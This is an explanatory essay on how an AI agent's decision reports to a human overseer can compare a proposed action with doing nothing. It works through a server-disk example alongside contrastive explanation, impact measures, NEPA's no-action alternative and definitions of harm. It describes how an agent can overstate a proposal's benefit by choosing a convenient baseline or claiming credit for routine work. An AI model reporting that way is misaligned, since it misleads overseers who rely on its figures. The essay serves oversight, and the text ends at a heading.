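# Doing nothing as the default comparison when an AI agent explains a decision

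## Why an explanation needs a comparison, and why doing nothing is an obvious one

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. The overseer is the person who approves, refuses or reviews those actions. A decision report is the agent's explanation to the overseer of an action it proposes or has taken.

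A decision report should explain why an agent chose an action, which is hard to do usefully without comparing the action with something else. Suppose an agent looks after a server whose disk is filling up, and one evening it proposes to delete some old log files. The overseer may know that this will free space, but she can't judge the proposal until she knows what would happen otherwise. If the server would go down overnight, the deletion looks urgent. If the agent could move the logs somewhere else, it looks careless, and if somebody would deal with the disk in the morning anyway, it looks pointless.

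The easiest comparison to think of is with doing nothing. Philosophers of explanation, designers of automated planners, psychologists who study moral judgement and officials who review the environmental effects of building projects have all had to work out how useful that comparison is, mostly without reading one another's work.

### Facts, foils and the difference condition

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" What happened is called the fact, and the alternative the questioner has in mind is called the foil. These terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Miller (2018) brought them to computer scientists in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that drew on more than 250 social science publications. For an agent, the fact is the action it proposes, and the foil is something else it might do, such as doing nothing.

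Changing the foil changes what counts as an answer. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years. The Indian government's failure to build up food reserves may explain why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries. Both causes are real, but if the neighbouring countries had the drought too, it doesn't explain the difference between them and India.

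Lipton's rule for picking the right cause is the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history that led to Q's not happening. His worked example is a trip by another philosopher, David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. Suppose Monash had invited him and Oxford had not. The invitation is a cause of his going to Monash, nothing corresponds to it on the Oxford side, and so it explains the choice. Lewis also wanted to be where he had good friends, and that wish was a cause of the trip as well, but he had good friends at Oxford, so it explains nothing about why he chose one over the other. Now suppose that both universities had invited him. The Monash invitation is still a cause of his going there, yet it no longer explains why he went there *rather than* to Oxford. (Lewis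 had proposed a looser test, on which it was enough to cite a cause of the one trip that would not have been a cause of the other. The Monash invitation passes that test even when Oxford has sent one too, which is Lipton's objection to it.)

The same condition applies to the server. The approaching outage explains why the agent would delete the logs rather than leave them alone. Archiving the logs would also prevent the outage, so the outage does not explain why the agent would delete them rather than archive them, just as invitations from both universities would not explain choosing one over the other.

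Lipton's account is awkward to apply when an agent compares its action with inaction. His condition works well when both sides of the contrast have a real history to inspect, such as two countries or two years. He concedes, crediting Jonathan Vogel with the point, that it fits badly when a cause disturbs the course of events and the foil is what would have happened without the disturbance. For example, a field bends a particle away from its straight path, but there is no second, undisturbed particle to look at. The same problem arises when an action is contrasted with doing nothing. Nobody can inspect the night on which the agent left the disk alone, so somebody has to forecast it, and the explanation can be no more reliable than that forecast.

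Philosophers still argue over whether every why-question has a foil. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some people who ask why are simply curious how a fact came about and want the whole causal chain. That may be right, but an overseer reviewing a proposal is choosing between courses of action, so her question has at least one foil whether or not she mentions it.

### Willie Sutton's answer

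People who ask why tend not to state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. The standard illustration of what can go wrong is a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton. In the story, someone asks Sutton why he robs banks, and he replies that that's where the money is. Sutton denied saying this, and according to the fact-checking site Snopes, he credited the line in his autobiography to "some enterprising reporter". The philosopher Alan Garfinkel still made good use of the story.

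Garfinkel argued that Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other things, when the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. By the difference condition, money in the vault answers the first question, because it distinguishes banks from other places he could rob, but not the second, because the money is there whether Sutton robs the bank or stays at home.

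An agent can give Sutton's answer without meaning to dodge the question. Suppose its report on the server reads, "I propose to delete the log files because they are the largest files that no running program needs." That explains why the agent picked the logs rather than other files, but it doesn't help an overseer who wonders whether the agent should touch the disk at all. The agent can also make the opposite mistake and explain at length why it must deal with the disk now, when the overseer accepted that an hour ago and wants to know why the agent proposes to delete the logs instead of moving them.

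### What people ask when they look at a plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, counted how often people's questions about a plan meant "rather than not at all". They work on automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. They showed three animated plans to 15 people aged 21 to 39, none of whom worked in planning. In the plans, a family of five crosses a river under rules about who may sail the boat, trucks and aeroplanes deliver six packages, and a robot puts objects into position on a grid. The participants watched each animation once to get to know it, then watched it again and wrote down questions until they ran out. They could ask anything about the river crossing, but the researchers told them to ask only about decisions or actions in the other two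 plans.

The 15 participants produced 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. Krarup and colleagues sorted the questions by foil. Participants most often asked why the plan used an action rather than not using it (75 questions, 45%). In another 35 (21%), they asked why the plan used one action rather than another. They asked why an action was missing in 17 questions and about order or timing in 24. The remaining 17 either had no contrast or had nothing to do with the plan, such as the one about why a pink square turned green.

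The 75 questions support inaction as a foil less strongly than they appear to, because of how the researchers sorted them. If a participant named another action that he or she had expected, the researchers put the question in the group of 35. If the participant named no alternative, they read the question as "rather than not being used". So some of the 75 reflect the researchers' default rather than what participants had in mind, and the published counts don't show how many. The ranking would reverse, at 56 to 54, if just 21 of those 75 questions came from people who were thinking of some other action.

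The results also call for care because only fifteen people took part. Each wrote about 11 questions, so one participant with a fixed habit of questioning could shift the totals noticeably. The one significance test that Krarup and colleagues report compares "why" questions with "how" and "what" questions, so it doesn't show which foil is most common. The participants also knew the rules of each puzzle and had nothing to approve or refuse. People ask different questions under other conditions. In earlier work that Krarup and colleagues cite, people assessed an agent that played the strategy game StarCraft, and more than 70% of their questions were "what" questions, mostly to find out what was going on.

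A study of this size can show that people with no training readily ask why a step is in a plan at all. Participants asked this often enough, across three rather different puzzles, that anyone who designs decision reports should expect the question. The study can't be used to estimate how often engineers who oversee servers would ask it. Participants were also asking about a plan with one step removed, not about an agent that does *nothing*, and when a step is removed, a planner will normally make a new plan that works around the gap.

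### When nobody states the foil

When an overseer asks only "why?", the agent can ask which alternative (the foil) she has in mind, if she is available. Often she isn't, because she may read the report hours later. The agent then has to guess the foil, cover every foil it can think of, or use a standard one.

People are fairly good at guessing which alternative someone has in mind when they ask why. In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg studied how they do it, using 200 adults in the United States and 15 short vignettes. In one group of vignettes, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. Participants chose what the questioner meant: why Sally instead of Frank, why open the window instead of not opening it, or why open the window instead of turning on the air conditioning. Separate groups judged the same alternatives in other ways. Some picked the event they thought could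 happen next, before they knew what Sally did, others picked the event closest to what happened, and others picked the event that could have happened instead. This last judgement, which Besch and Gerstenberg call hindsight expectation, correlated best with participants' choices of what the questioner meant, at 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation.

So people compare an action with not doing it when the situation makes that the natural comparison, not by default. Besch and Gerstenberg argue that the air conditioning becomes the likeliest foil in the version where only Frank wants cooler air, the air outside is hotter than the air inside, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Similarly, an overseer who knows that her company has a good log archive would probably wonder why an agent wants to delete the logs instead of archiving them.

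Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same 15 vignettes to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most popular human choice of foil in 12 of them and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two much smaller models matched it in 6 and 5. Newer models may well do better, but a silent guess would still be a problem, because an overseer who gets a fluent answer to the wrong question may not notice. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to spell out the foil. The same advice applies to an agent that writes a report before anyone has asked a question.

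An explanation that covers every foil avoids guessing which one the questioner has in mind, but it is longer. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works with agents whose programmers set out beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, with the available options arranged in a tree. In his running example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a better coffee machine was out of her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the coffee shop's. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. When the questioner gives no foil, Winikoff's method collects every action the agent could have taken at the relevant choice points and keeps any reason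 that is relevant to the comparison with at least one of them.

Winikoff's tests with human subjects gave some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers and trusted the system more when they got them. In some situations, a full explanation did worse than no explanation. However, Winikoff's method counts only other actions in the tree as foils, so it leaves out doing nothing unless the programmer has written it in as an option.

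The obvious candidate for a standard foil is plain negation, which reads "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?", but Miller reports Lipton's objection that answering such a question would require giving *all* the causes of P. "Not deleting the logs" covers archiving them, deleting half of them, deleting them at midnight and waking somebody up, as well as leaving the machine alone. No single difference separates deletion from all of these. Lipton also sees a difficulty in that answering the question means working backwards in time to decide which earlier events would have been different. If Johnson had not won the race, it might have been because he had trained less, tripped or stayed in bed.

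Doing nothing is one member of the collection, and it avoids both problems. It is specific enough to have an answer, and the agent can reason forwards from the moment of decision, leaving out its own action and working out what would follow. But an agent that has compared deletion with inaction has answered a narrower question than "why delete the logs rather than not delete them?", and it should word its report accordingly.

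### The basic case for inaction

Doing nothing is a good first comparison because it is always available. Other alternatives, such as using an archive or calling an engineer, may not be possible, but an agent can refrain from using whatever tools and permissions it has. Every decision report can therefore include this comparison, which gives an overseer a common standard for reports about very different actions.

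Using inaction as the comparison also means the agent doesn't have to guess what the overseer is thinking. It needs to know about disks and staff rotas, which it can look up, but not what she expected or which option she favours. If it states the comparison ("compared with leaving the disk alone"), she can see at once whether that is the one she had in mind.

The most attractive argument for this comparison, and also the weakest, is that it seems to match the overseer's power to refuse. If she refuses the deletion, it does not happen, so the consequences of inaction look like the consequences of her refusal. But a refusal rarely ends the matter. She might then move the logs herself or tell the agent to come back with a less drastic option, and neither of these is inaction.

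Two cautions apply even where the match is good. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, a study of 340 adults, found that people who committed to one contrast were worse at discovering other patterns that also predicted the outcome. The participants were looking for patterns in noisy data, so the result applies loosely at best to people supervising an AI agent. Still, it is some reason to worry about a report form with room for only one comparison. People also tend to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting (omission bias), so inaction is not a neutral baseline.

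### A disk that fills overnight

In this example, the server's disk is 80% full at 22:00 and fills by 2 percentage points an hour, so it will be full at 08:00. A full disk causes an outage, which costs $50,000. Staff arrive at 07:00 and prevent the outage with probability 0.6.

The agent proposes to delete the old logs. This removes the risk of an outage but has a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100. The agent could also keep the server running by archiving the logs itself or by waking an engineer to archive them. The expected loss for each option is the sum of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability.

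| Option at 22:00 | Where the cost comes from | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40% chance of an outage that costs 50 | 20 |
| Delete the old logs | 4% chance of a loss of 100 | 4 |
| Archive the old logs | Fixed cost of archiving | 2 |
| Wake an engineer | Call-out and archiving together | 3 |

The first comparison uses the top two rows. If the agent does nothing, staff fail to prevent the outage with probability 0.4, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20. Deletion has an expected loss of 0.04 × 100 = 4. Deletion therefore looks better than inaction by 16, and an overseer who had only those two options and believed the figures would have good reason to approve it.

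She cannot learn from the 16 why the agent chose deletion. Miller distinguishes explanation in the strict sense, which gives the causes of a decision, from justification, which gives reasons to think the decision was good. The comparison with inaction is a justification. The agent might have chosen deletion because it weighed 20 against 4, or because an old clean-up script was the first thing it found on the server, and the difference would be 16 either way.

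## Stating what "nothing" means in the case at hand

The gain of 16 depends on what the agent keeps doing while it "does nothing", which the table omits. Suppose the agent already has a routine, approved by the overseer months ago, of removing temporary logs. Programs on the server write enough data to fill 4 percentage points of the disk every hour, and the routine clears half of that, so the disk fills by only 2 points an hour. In the table, "do nothing" meant leaving the old logs alone and continuing the routine.

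If "nothing" means the agent is off, the clearing stops and the disk fills by 4 points an hour. The remaining 20 points last five hours, so the disk is full at 03:00, four hours before any staff arrive. The outage is then certain and costs $50,000. Deletion still costs $4,000, so it now saves $46,000 compared with doing nothing.

The extra 30 is the value of the routine clearing, which cuts tonight's expected loss from 50 to 20 whether or not the overseer approves the deletion. An agent that reports 46 is crediting its proposal with work it would do anyway. This mistake can reverse a decision. If the deletion had a 30% chance of causing the loss of 100, its expected loss would be 30. That would still be 20 better than having the agent off, but 10 worse than leaving the logs alone and keeping up the routine.

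### Five meanings of doing nothing

An agent that compares its action with "doing nothing" could have at least five courses of events in mind.

| What "nothing" means | What happens to the routine clearing | Expected cost | Gain from deleting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skips one step, then deletes the logs | It continues | About 4 | About 0 |
| The agent keeps to its routine all night | It continues | 20 | 16 |
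| The agent stops all activity | It stops | 50 | 46 |
| Somebody switches the agent off | It stops | 50, or less if anyone notices | Up to 46 |
| Nobody ever deployed the agent | Depends on what the company would have used instead | Unknown | Unknown |

Skipping one step (a single no-op) makes almost no difference because it only postpones the deletion by a few minutes. It is a poor comparison for a decision about the whole night, but it works if the overseer wants to know whether her approval can wait until after dinner.

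Even a single no-op needs a description. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for AI systems that change the world as little as possible, gives an empty string as an example of an output we would consider doing nothing. That suits an agent built on a language model, but the effect of an empty string depends on the software around the model. One program might wait and call the model again. Another might treat the empty reply as the end of the job and shut the agent down, which would also stop the clearing. The same output would then lead to an expected cost of 20 on one system and 50 on the other.

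Stopping all activity can also do harm directly. Naiff and Goel repeat an example from earlier work, a self-driving car that is about to take a curve and crashes if it does nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that imagining the agent idle from the start may not help, because it may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving. Even bad steering usually compares well with a crash. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with a policy that experts know to be safe, but they concede that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. For the car, that policy might be to stay in lane at a sensible speed, which is closer to continuing a routine than to stopping.

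### Never deployed, or deployed and idle

The distinction between an absent agent and an idle one first came up in work on impact measures, which are penalties meant to stop an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) gave the system the utility function U = u − μR, where u rewards the task, R measures the system's impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They measured impact against a baseline world in which nobody ever successfully turns the AI on.

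In one proposal, "nothing" means that the AI never starts. In the thought experiment behind it, the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. If X is the signal's arrival, the AI has a low impact when the world given X is not too different from the world given not-X.

Later researchers mostly used a different definition, which Lindner and colleagues set out. In this definition, the agent exists, and at every step from its starting state it takes an action that does nothing. Lindner and colleagues note in a footnote that this is "slightly different" from Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings.

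On an office server the difference could be large, because people who know that an agent is watching the disk tend to stop watching it themselves. Suppose that before the company installed the agent, an engineer on the late shift checked the disk every evening and safely made room when it was getting full. If the company had never deployed the agent, she would have dealt with the problem by 22:00, and there would be no outage for the deletion to prevent. If the agent is deployed but takes no new action, she no longer checks, so inaction leads to a loss of 20. Deletion is then 16 better than inaction, and the agent gets credit for removing a risk that its presence helped create.

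16 is still the right number for tonight, because the engineer has gone home and the overseer has to decide about the disk as it is. But she shouldn't add up a year of such gains and conclude that the agent was worth deploying, because that requires a comparison with never having deployed it.

Armstrong and Levinstein saw the problem of mere presence and proposed sealing the AI in a box so that people could not tell whether it was active. Any visible impact would then come from its decisions rather than its existence. An agent that has to send reports to an overseer can't be hidden in this way.

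Their baseline is also harder to imagine than it seems. They admit that if the start signal failed, people would probably just try turning the AI on again, so a world without the AI would soon become one in which it started a little late. Similarly, if somebody switches off a server agent at 22:00 and an engineer notices and restarts it at 23:00, the disk has filled by 2 more percentage points and the outage is still hours away.

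Records can also mislead when they are used to forecast what would happen without an agent. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but they note that one might want to know what turning the AI on *causes* rather than what its being on is evidence of. Suppose the records show no outages from a full disk on any past night when the server agent was off. On most of those nights, the whole server may have been down for maintenance, with nothing writing to the disk. The agent's absence would then look harmless, even though switching it off on a busy night would bring the server down by 03:00.

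### Two readings of "no action" in environmental review

Officials in the United States have faced the same ambiguity for decades. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major proposals before deciding on them. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which advises the President and federal agencies on the law, used to have regulations that required a full study to include "the alternative of no action" but did not define the phrase.

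CEQ (1981) gave "no action" two meanings. For a proposed project, it means that the project does not go ahead. When a federal agency is revising something like a land management plan, it means that present management continues at the same intensity until somebody changes it. CEQ dismissed a comparison with no management at all as "a useless academic exercise".

The proposal to delete the old logs is like a project, and the routine clearing is like a management programme that continues whether or not the project goes ahead. Under CEQ's approach, the deletion therefore gains 16. The gain is 46 only when compared with abandoning the routine, which nobody has suggested. If the agent proposed changing the routine itself, for instance by clearing temporary logs twice as often, the natural comparison would be with the present schedule.

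CEQ's distinction is less helpful when the decision is whether an existing activity may continue. *Defining the no action alternative for NEPA document of continuing actions*, a technical report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, identifies the problem cases as the relicensing of existing projects and decisions to keep operating existing facilities or programmes. When a hydroelectric dam's licence is about to run out, "no action" by the regulator could mean that the dam must shut down, because it has no licence, or that it keeps running as it does today, because nobody has changed anything. The effects of a new licence look very different depending on which baseline is used. The report also raises the question of whether listing "no action" in a study makes federal agencies consider it seriously. That is doubtful when "no action" means closing a working dam.

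An agent's permissions can run out in the same way. Suppose the permission for the routine clearing expires at 22:00 and the agent asks the overseer to renew it. If she does nothing, the clearing stops, and the loss from inaction really is 50. Renewal alone reduces the loss to 20, a gain of 30. Renewal and deletion together reduce it to 4, a gain of 46. An agent requesting both should therefore report a gain of 46, split into 30 for the renewal and 16 for the deletion, so that she can approve the renewal and refuse the deletion.

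CEQ's distinction is useful only for its reasoning, because it no longer has official standing. CEQ now marks every page of the 1981 memorandum as withdrawn and warns readers not to rely on it for the council's current views. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program records that on June 29, 2026, CEQ withdrew 18 guidance memos issued between 1976 and 2024, probably including this one, and described many of its guidance documents as obsolete or inconsistent with current law or policy. According to the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026), CEQ will review the withdrawn documents and may update or replace some. CEQ had already rescinded the regulations behind the memorandum through a 2025 interim rule, which it confirmed in January with *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Federal agencies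 now follow their own procedures.

The statute still contains the phrase. *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), a non-binding memorandum that Scarlett issued as CEQ's chairman, quotes the text as Congress amended it in 2023. That text refers to "a no action alternative" and calls for an analysis of the harms of not acting, but does not specify whether "no action" means dropping a project or continuing present management.

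### When doing nothing lets the act happen

In its 1981 memorandum, CEQ also asked that the analysis of "no action" include what other people would do if the federal agency did nothing. For example, if refusing permission for a railroad to a facility would lead somebody to build a road and send more trucks, the analysis should include the road and the trucks.

Current guidance is narrower. Following a Supreme Court decision of May 2025, Scarlett tells federal agencies that NEPA doesn't require them to analyse the effects of separate projects that a third party would have to initiate. Her guidance concerns the effects of going ahead with a proposal and may not apply to the effects of refusing one, but an agency could plausibly cite it for leaving out the trucks. The Court was worried that reviews were taking longer and longer as agencies tried to protect themselves from lawsuits. An overseer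 with only one disk to consider doesn't have that problem, so the older advice is better for her.

The 60% chance that staff prevent the outage is a forecast of this sort. An agent that forgot about the staff would treat the 08:00 outage as certain, put the loss from doing nothing at 50 and report a gain of 46. It would report the same gain if it assumed it was switched off, so the overseer couldn't tell from the number which mistake it had made.

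Sometimes another person or program is about to do the very thing under discussion. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, separate two kinds of inaction that are easy to confuse here. Agent-level inaction means that the agent does not act to change what would otherwise happen, which they call the default trajectory. Outcome-level inaction means that the event in question does not take place. They illustrate this with a badly injured deer, which a friend of the agent can put down to end its suffering. If the friend is waiting for an instruction and the agent gives none, the deer lives on in pain. If the friend will go ahead unless stopped and the agent does nothing, the deer dies. The agent is equally passive in both versions, with opposite results. (Lee and colleagues use pairs like this to test whether language models favour inaction as such.)

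The disk example works the same way if a colleague has scheduled a script to delete the same old logs at midnight. The disk will be only 84% full by then, so the script will prevent the outage, with the same 4% risk of losing something valuable. If the agent does nothing, the script still deletes the logs, and the expected loss is 4. The agent's proposal to delete them at 22:00 has the same expected loss, so it is no better than doing nothing.

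Suppose the agent wants to cancel the script and keep the logs. This requires the agent to step in, though an overseer who skims the report may well take "keep the logs" for the passive option. It also raises the expected cost from 4 to 20, so the agent would have to show that the logs are worth at least the difference.

The overseer can also do nothing, and the result may differ from what happens when the agent does nothing. If the company lets the agent go ahead unless she objects within an hour, her silence leads to the deletion. She then can't tell from a phrase such as "if nothing is done" whether she has to act to keep the logs.

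### Putting the meaning into the report

To make the comparison usable, the agent has to state which of its routines continue, what it expects other people and programs to do, and what period it has in mind. The period is the easiest of these to forget. Naiff and Goel point out that a forecast has to run long enough to include an action's delayed effects. If the forecast for the disk stops at 06:00, it includes no outage, and deleting the logs looks like a risk with no benefit. If it stops at noon, it includes the outage but may miss the harm from the deletion, since nobody may look for the missing logs until weeks later. The agent therefore needs to state both how long it would refrain from acting and how far ahead it has counted the consequences.

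For the original case, the agent needs only a few sentences: "I compared deleting the old logs with leaving them in place until staff take over at 07:00. Until then I would keep clearing temporary logs every hour. I think there is a 60% chance that staff will prevent the outage, and I know of no other job that will delete the old logs. I counted losses over the next 30 days." An overseer who knows that most of the morning shift is on holiday can then see a reason to doubt the 60% estimate.

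## Forecasting what inaction would cost, and checking the forecast

The case for deleting the old logs depends on the agent's estimate of a 40% chance of an outage if it leaves them alone, and the agent is also the one asking for permission to delete them. If the real chance were 4%, inaction would have an expected loss of 2 and deletion would still have an expected loss of 4, so the overseer should refuse. She needs to know how bad inaction could be, and whether the agent's forecasts of it tend to come true.

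### Jobs in which an agent can't safely stop

As Lindner and colleagues point out, doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot but not for a self-driving car on a highway. A moving car stays safe only while somebody keeps making corrections, and a no-op stops those corrections. Waiting is less risky with the disk, where the agent could leave the old logs alone for hours without losing any options.

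An agent that compared each turn of the wheel with letting go could truthfully report an enormous gain every time, because almost any driving is better than a crash. The same baseline causes a different problem in impact measures, which penalize an agent more the further the outcome is from the baseline. If the baseline is a wreck, the agent is penalized for keeping the car on the road. Lindner and colleagues think this is a particular problem when designers restart the baseline from the previous moment at every step, because the car is then nearly always moving. The car may also be moving when a human hands over control.

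Lindner and colleagues call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. Their partial answer is to use a policy that experts know to be safe. This could be a fallback, a routine that brings the system to a state where it no longer needs steering. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes one for self-driving cars. The car alerts the driver and gives him 10 seconds to take control. If he doesn't react, it flashes its emergency lights, slows down and eventually stops. An agent that compared its steering with this fallback could claim credit only for how much better the steering did than a controlled stop.

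A fallback works only if there is time for it. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds, so it doesn't have time to give a 10-second warning. It steers into the safety fence instead and injures its driver, Bob. The obstacle is a stopped car, which suggests that stopping isn't always safe for others. On the server, routinely clearing temporary logs is an adequate fallback until the disk fills at 08:00, and the agent should mention that limit when it uses the routine as its comparison.

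### Whether failing to act counts as harm

Under the most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The car didn't harm Bob by that definition, because doing nothing would have injured him much more severely. But the definition leaves open what would have happened instead of the action, and two groups of computer scientists have specified this differently.

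Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the comparison an explicit input, the default action, which they write as ā. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y. The harm is then

h = Σ P(y* under ā | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum is over the outcomes y* that the default action might have produced. P is the probability of each outcome, given what actually happened, and U is how good an outcome is for the person affected. The result is how much better off she would have been under the default, on average, counting zero for any outcome that would have left her no better off. Swapping the two U terms gives the benefit.

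Richens and colleagues argue that the default need not be "do nothing", and their medical example shows why. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die, so 80% survive. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected score for an untreated patient is 0.5.

If a doctor leaves the patient untreated when clinical guidelines require treatment 1, the natural default is to treat. Treatment 1 would raise the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8 and never kills anyone, so the expected harm of withholding it is 0.3. If a passer-by with no duty of care leaves the same patient untreated, the natural default is not to treat, so the harm is 0. The patient's chances are the same in both cases, and only the default differs. Richens and colleagues add that the passer-by's failure to help may still be morally reprehensible,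 but they class it as a failure to benefit the patient rather than as harm.

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead, a level d below which an outcome counts as bad for the person. Utilities run from 0 to 1. An event X = x that leads to outcome o harms someone if two conditions hold for some alternative x′:

- H1: u(o) < d. The outcome is worse than the default level.
- H2: X = x rather than x′ causes o rather than some other outcome o′, and u(o) < u(o′). The event made the difference between a worse outcome and a better one.

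The harm is strict if a third condition also holds:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have followed from x′. The alternative would have turned out no worse.

In the medical case, suppose a patient dies whom treatment 1 would have cured. If he was entitled to expect treatment, d is the utility of surviving, and withholding the treatment harmed him. If he wasn't, one could set d at the utility of dying, and then H1 fails. Similarly, in an example from Beckers and colleagues, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

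Their definition also distinguishes the two sides of Bob's dispute. Hitting the fence has a utility of 0.5, hitting the stationary car 0, and escaping uninjured 1. If d is 1, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right, alerting him would have led to a utility of 1, and the harm was strict.

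Each group has found counterexamples to the other's definition of harm. Beckers and colleagues object that, on the Richens definition, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. Yet a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare allergic reaction has surely harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that someone who asks whether the drug did harm has "no treatment" in mind as the default, whatever the guidelines require. Richens and colleagues object in turn that a default utility is tied to an outcome, not to a particular agent. In their example, Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if Alice had given him a golf club. Eve's robbery must count as harm, so the default utility d has to be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery, but this implies that Alice also harmed him merely by keeping her clubs.

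Beckers and colleagues let the default vary with context, which may allow them to avoid the problem. Neither group offers a general method for choosing the default, and both see the freedom to choose it as an advantage.

The objection about default actions matters for decision reports because if the agent always uses inaction as its default, the harm of inaction is always zero: the formula subtracts a number from itself. An outage the agent could have prevented then counts only as a benefit it failed to provide. That seems right for the old logs, which nobody has told the agent to delete, but it is wrong for the routine clearing, which is the agent's job. Stopping the clearing would have an expected harm of 30 compared with doing it. Whichever default the agent uses, the overseer needs to see the expected damage from inaction separately.

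### What federal agencies must write about not acting

Section 102 of the U.S. Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) requires a federal agency writing a full environmental study to include a reasonable range of alternatives. If one of these is "no action", the agency must analyse "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing the proposed agency action". Congress added the duty to analyse these impacts in 2023, in amendments that the Council on Environmental Quality says draw on its own regulations, decades of practice and court decisions.

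The clause requires an analysis of the harm done by dropping a project but doesn't mention the good that dropping it might do. The neighbouring clauses partly fill this gap by requiring the federal agency to describe the foreseeable effects of its proposal, including the adverse effects it can't avoid. The clause is also limited to environmental effects.

Its treatment of inaction as an option is odder. Alternatives have to be technically and economically feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal", which inaction often can't do. If the proposal is for a new road, for example, not building it usually leaves the need unmet. The clumsy wording allows other readings, but it fits the view that "no action" is included for comparison, not as a serious candidate.

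According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, the courts decided that the Act is procedural. It requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their proposals and to inform the public. An agency can therefore conclude that "no action" would be better for the environment and still build the project.

Ahmad's *The Baseline Bar* (2017) argues that "no action" does more to move projects forward than to halt them. Ahmad is a law professor who wants fewer oil, gas and mining projects, and she wrote before the 2023 amendments, so her article isn't conclusive evidence of how reviews work now. Even a count showing that federal agencies rarely choose "no action" would be hard to interpret, because agencies may drop their worst proposals before any study begins.

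Her remedy is useful outside environmental law. She proposes a "baseline bar", a threshold on environmental, social and economic measures at which the study must recommend "no action".

### An entry for inaction, with a break-even point

An agent can give inaction its own entry, as detailed as the one for the action it proposes. For the disk, the two entries might look like this.

| | Leave the old logs alone | Delete the old logs |
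|---|---|---|
| Probability of a loss | 40% | 4% |
| Size of the loss | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| When it would happen | 08:00 tomorrow | When somebody needs a missing log, perhaps weeks later |
| Who would bear it | Customers who can't use the service, and the company | The team that needed the log |
| Expected cost | $20,000 | $4,000 |

The timing shows the overseer how long she has. If the loss would come at 08:00, she has most of the night to check the staff rota or ask a colleague, whereas Bob had 8 seconds. The row on who bears the loss matters because the expected cost combines losses to different people, and she might reasonably accept a bigger risk to her own team's records than to her customers.

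The agent should also state the break-even point, the probability of an outage at which deletion and inaction have the same expected cost. Inaction has an expected cost of $50,000 times the probability of an outage, and deletion costs $4,000 regardless, so deletion is cheaper whenever the probability is above 4/50, or 8%.

The break-even point makes the overseer's decision easier. To approve the deletion, she only has to believe that staff would prevent the outage less than 92% of the time, even if she can't tell whether the true figure is 60% or 75%. If the break-even chance of an outage were 38%, the forecast of 40% would be little help, because a small error would reverse the decision.

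She can test the other figures the same way. With the outage probability at 40%, deletion is still the better of the two if an outage costs more than $10,000, or if the chance of losing something valuable is under 20%.

These sums give equal weight to harm that the agent causes and harm that it prevents. Richens and colleagues provide a way to adjust for overseers who disagree with that weighting. They prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. If the two risks in the disk case are independent, deletion has an expected benefit of 19.2, from nights when it prevents an outage and loses nothing. Its expected harm is 3.2, from nights when the missing logs do more damage than inaction would have. The difference is 16, the same as before.

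Richens and colleagues call an agent harm-averse if it gives harm extra weight. If the overseer counts harm double, deletion still has a net benefit of 19.2 − 6.4 = 12.8, but the outage must be more likely to justify deletion than if harm were counted once. With an outage probability of p, the benefit is 48p and the harm is 4 − 2p, so deletion breaks even when 48p = 2(4 − 2p), at about 15%.

### Why the forecast may come out too high

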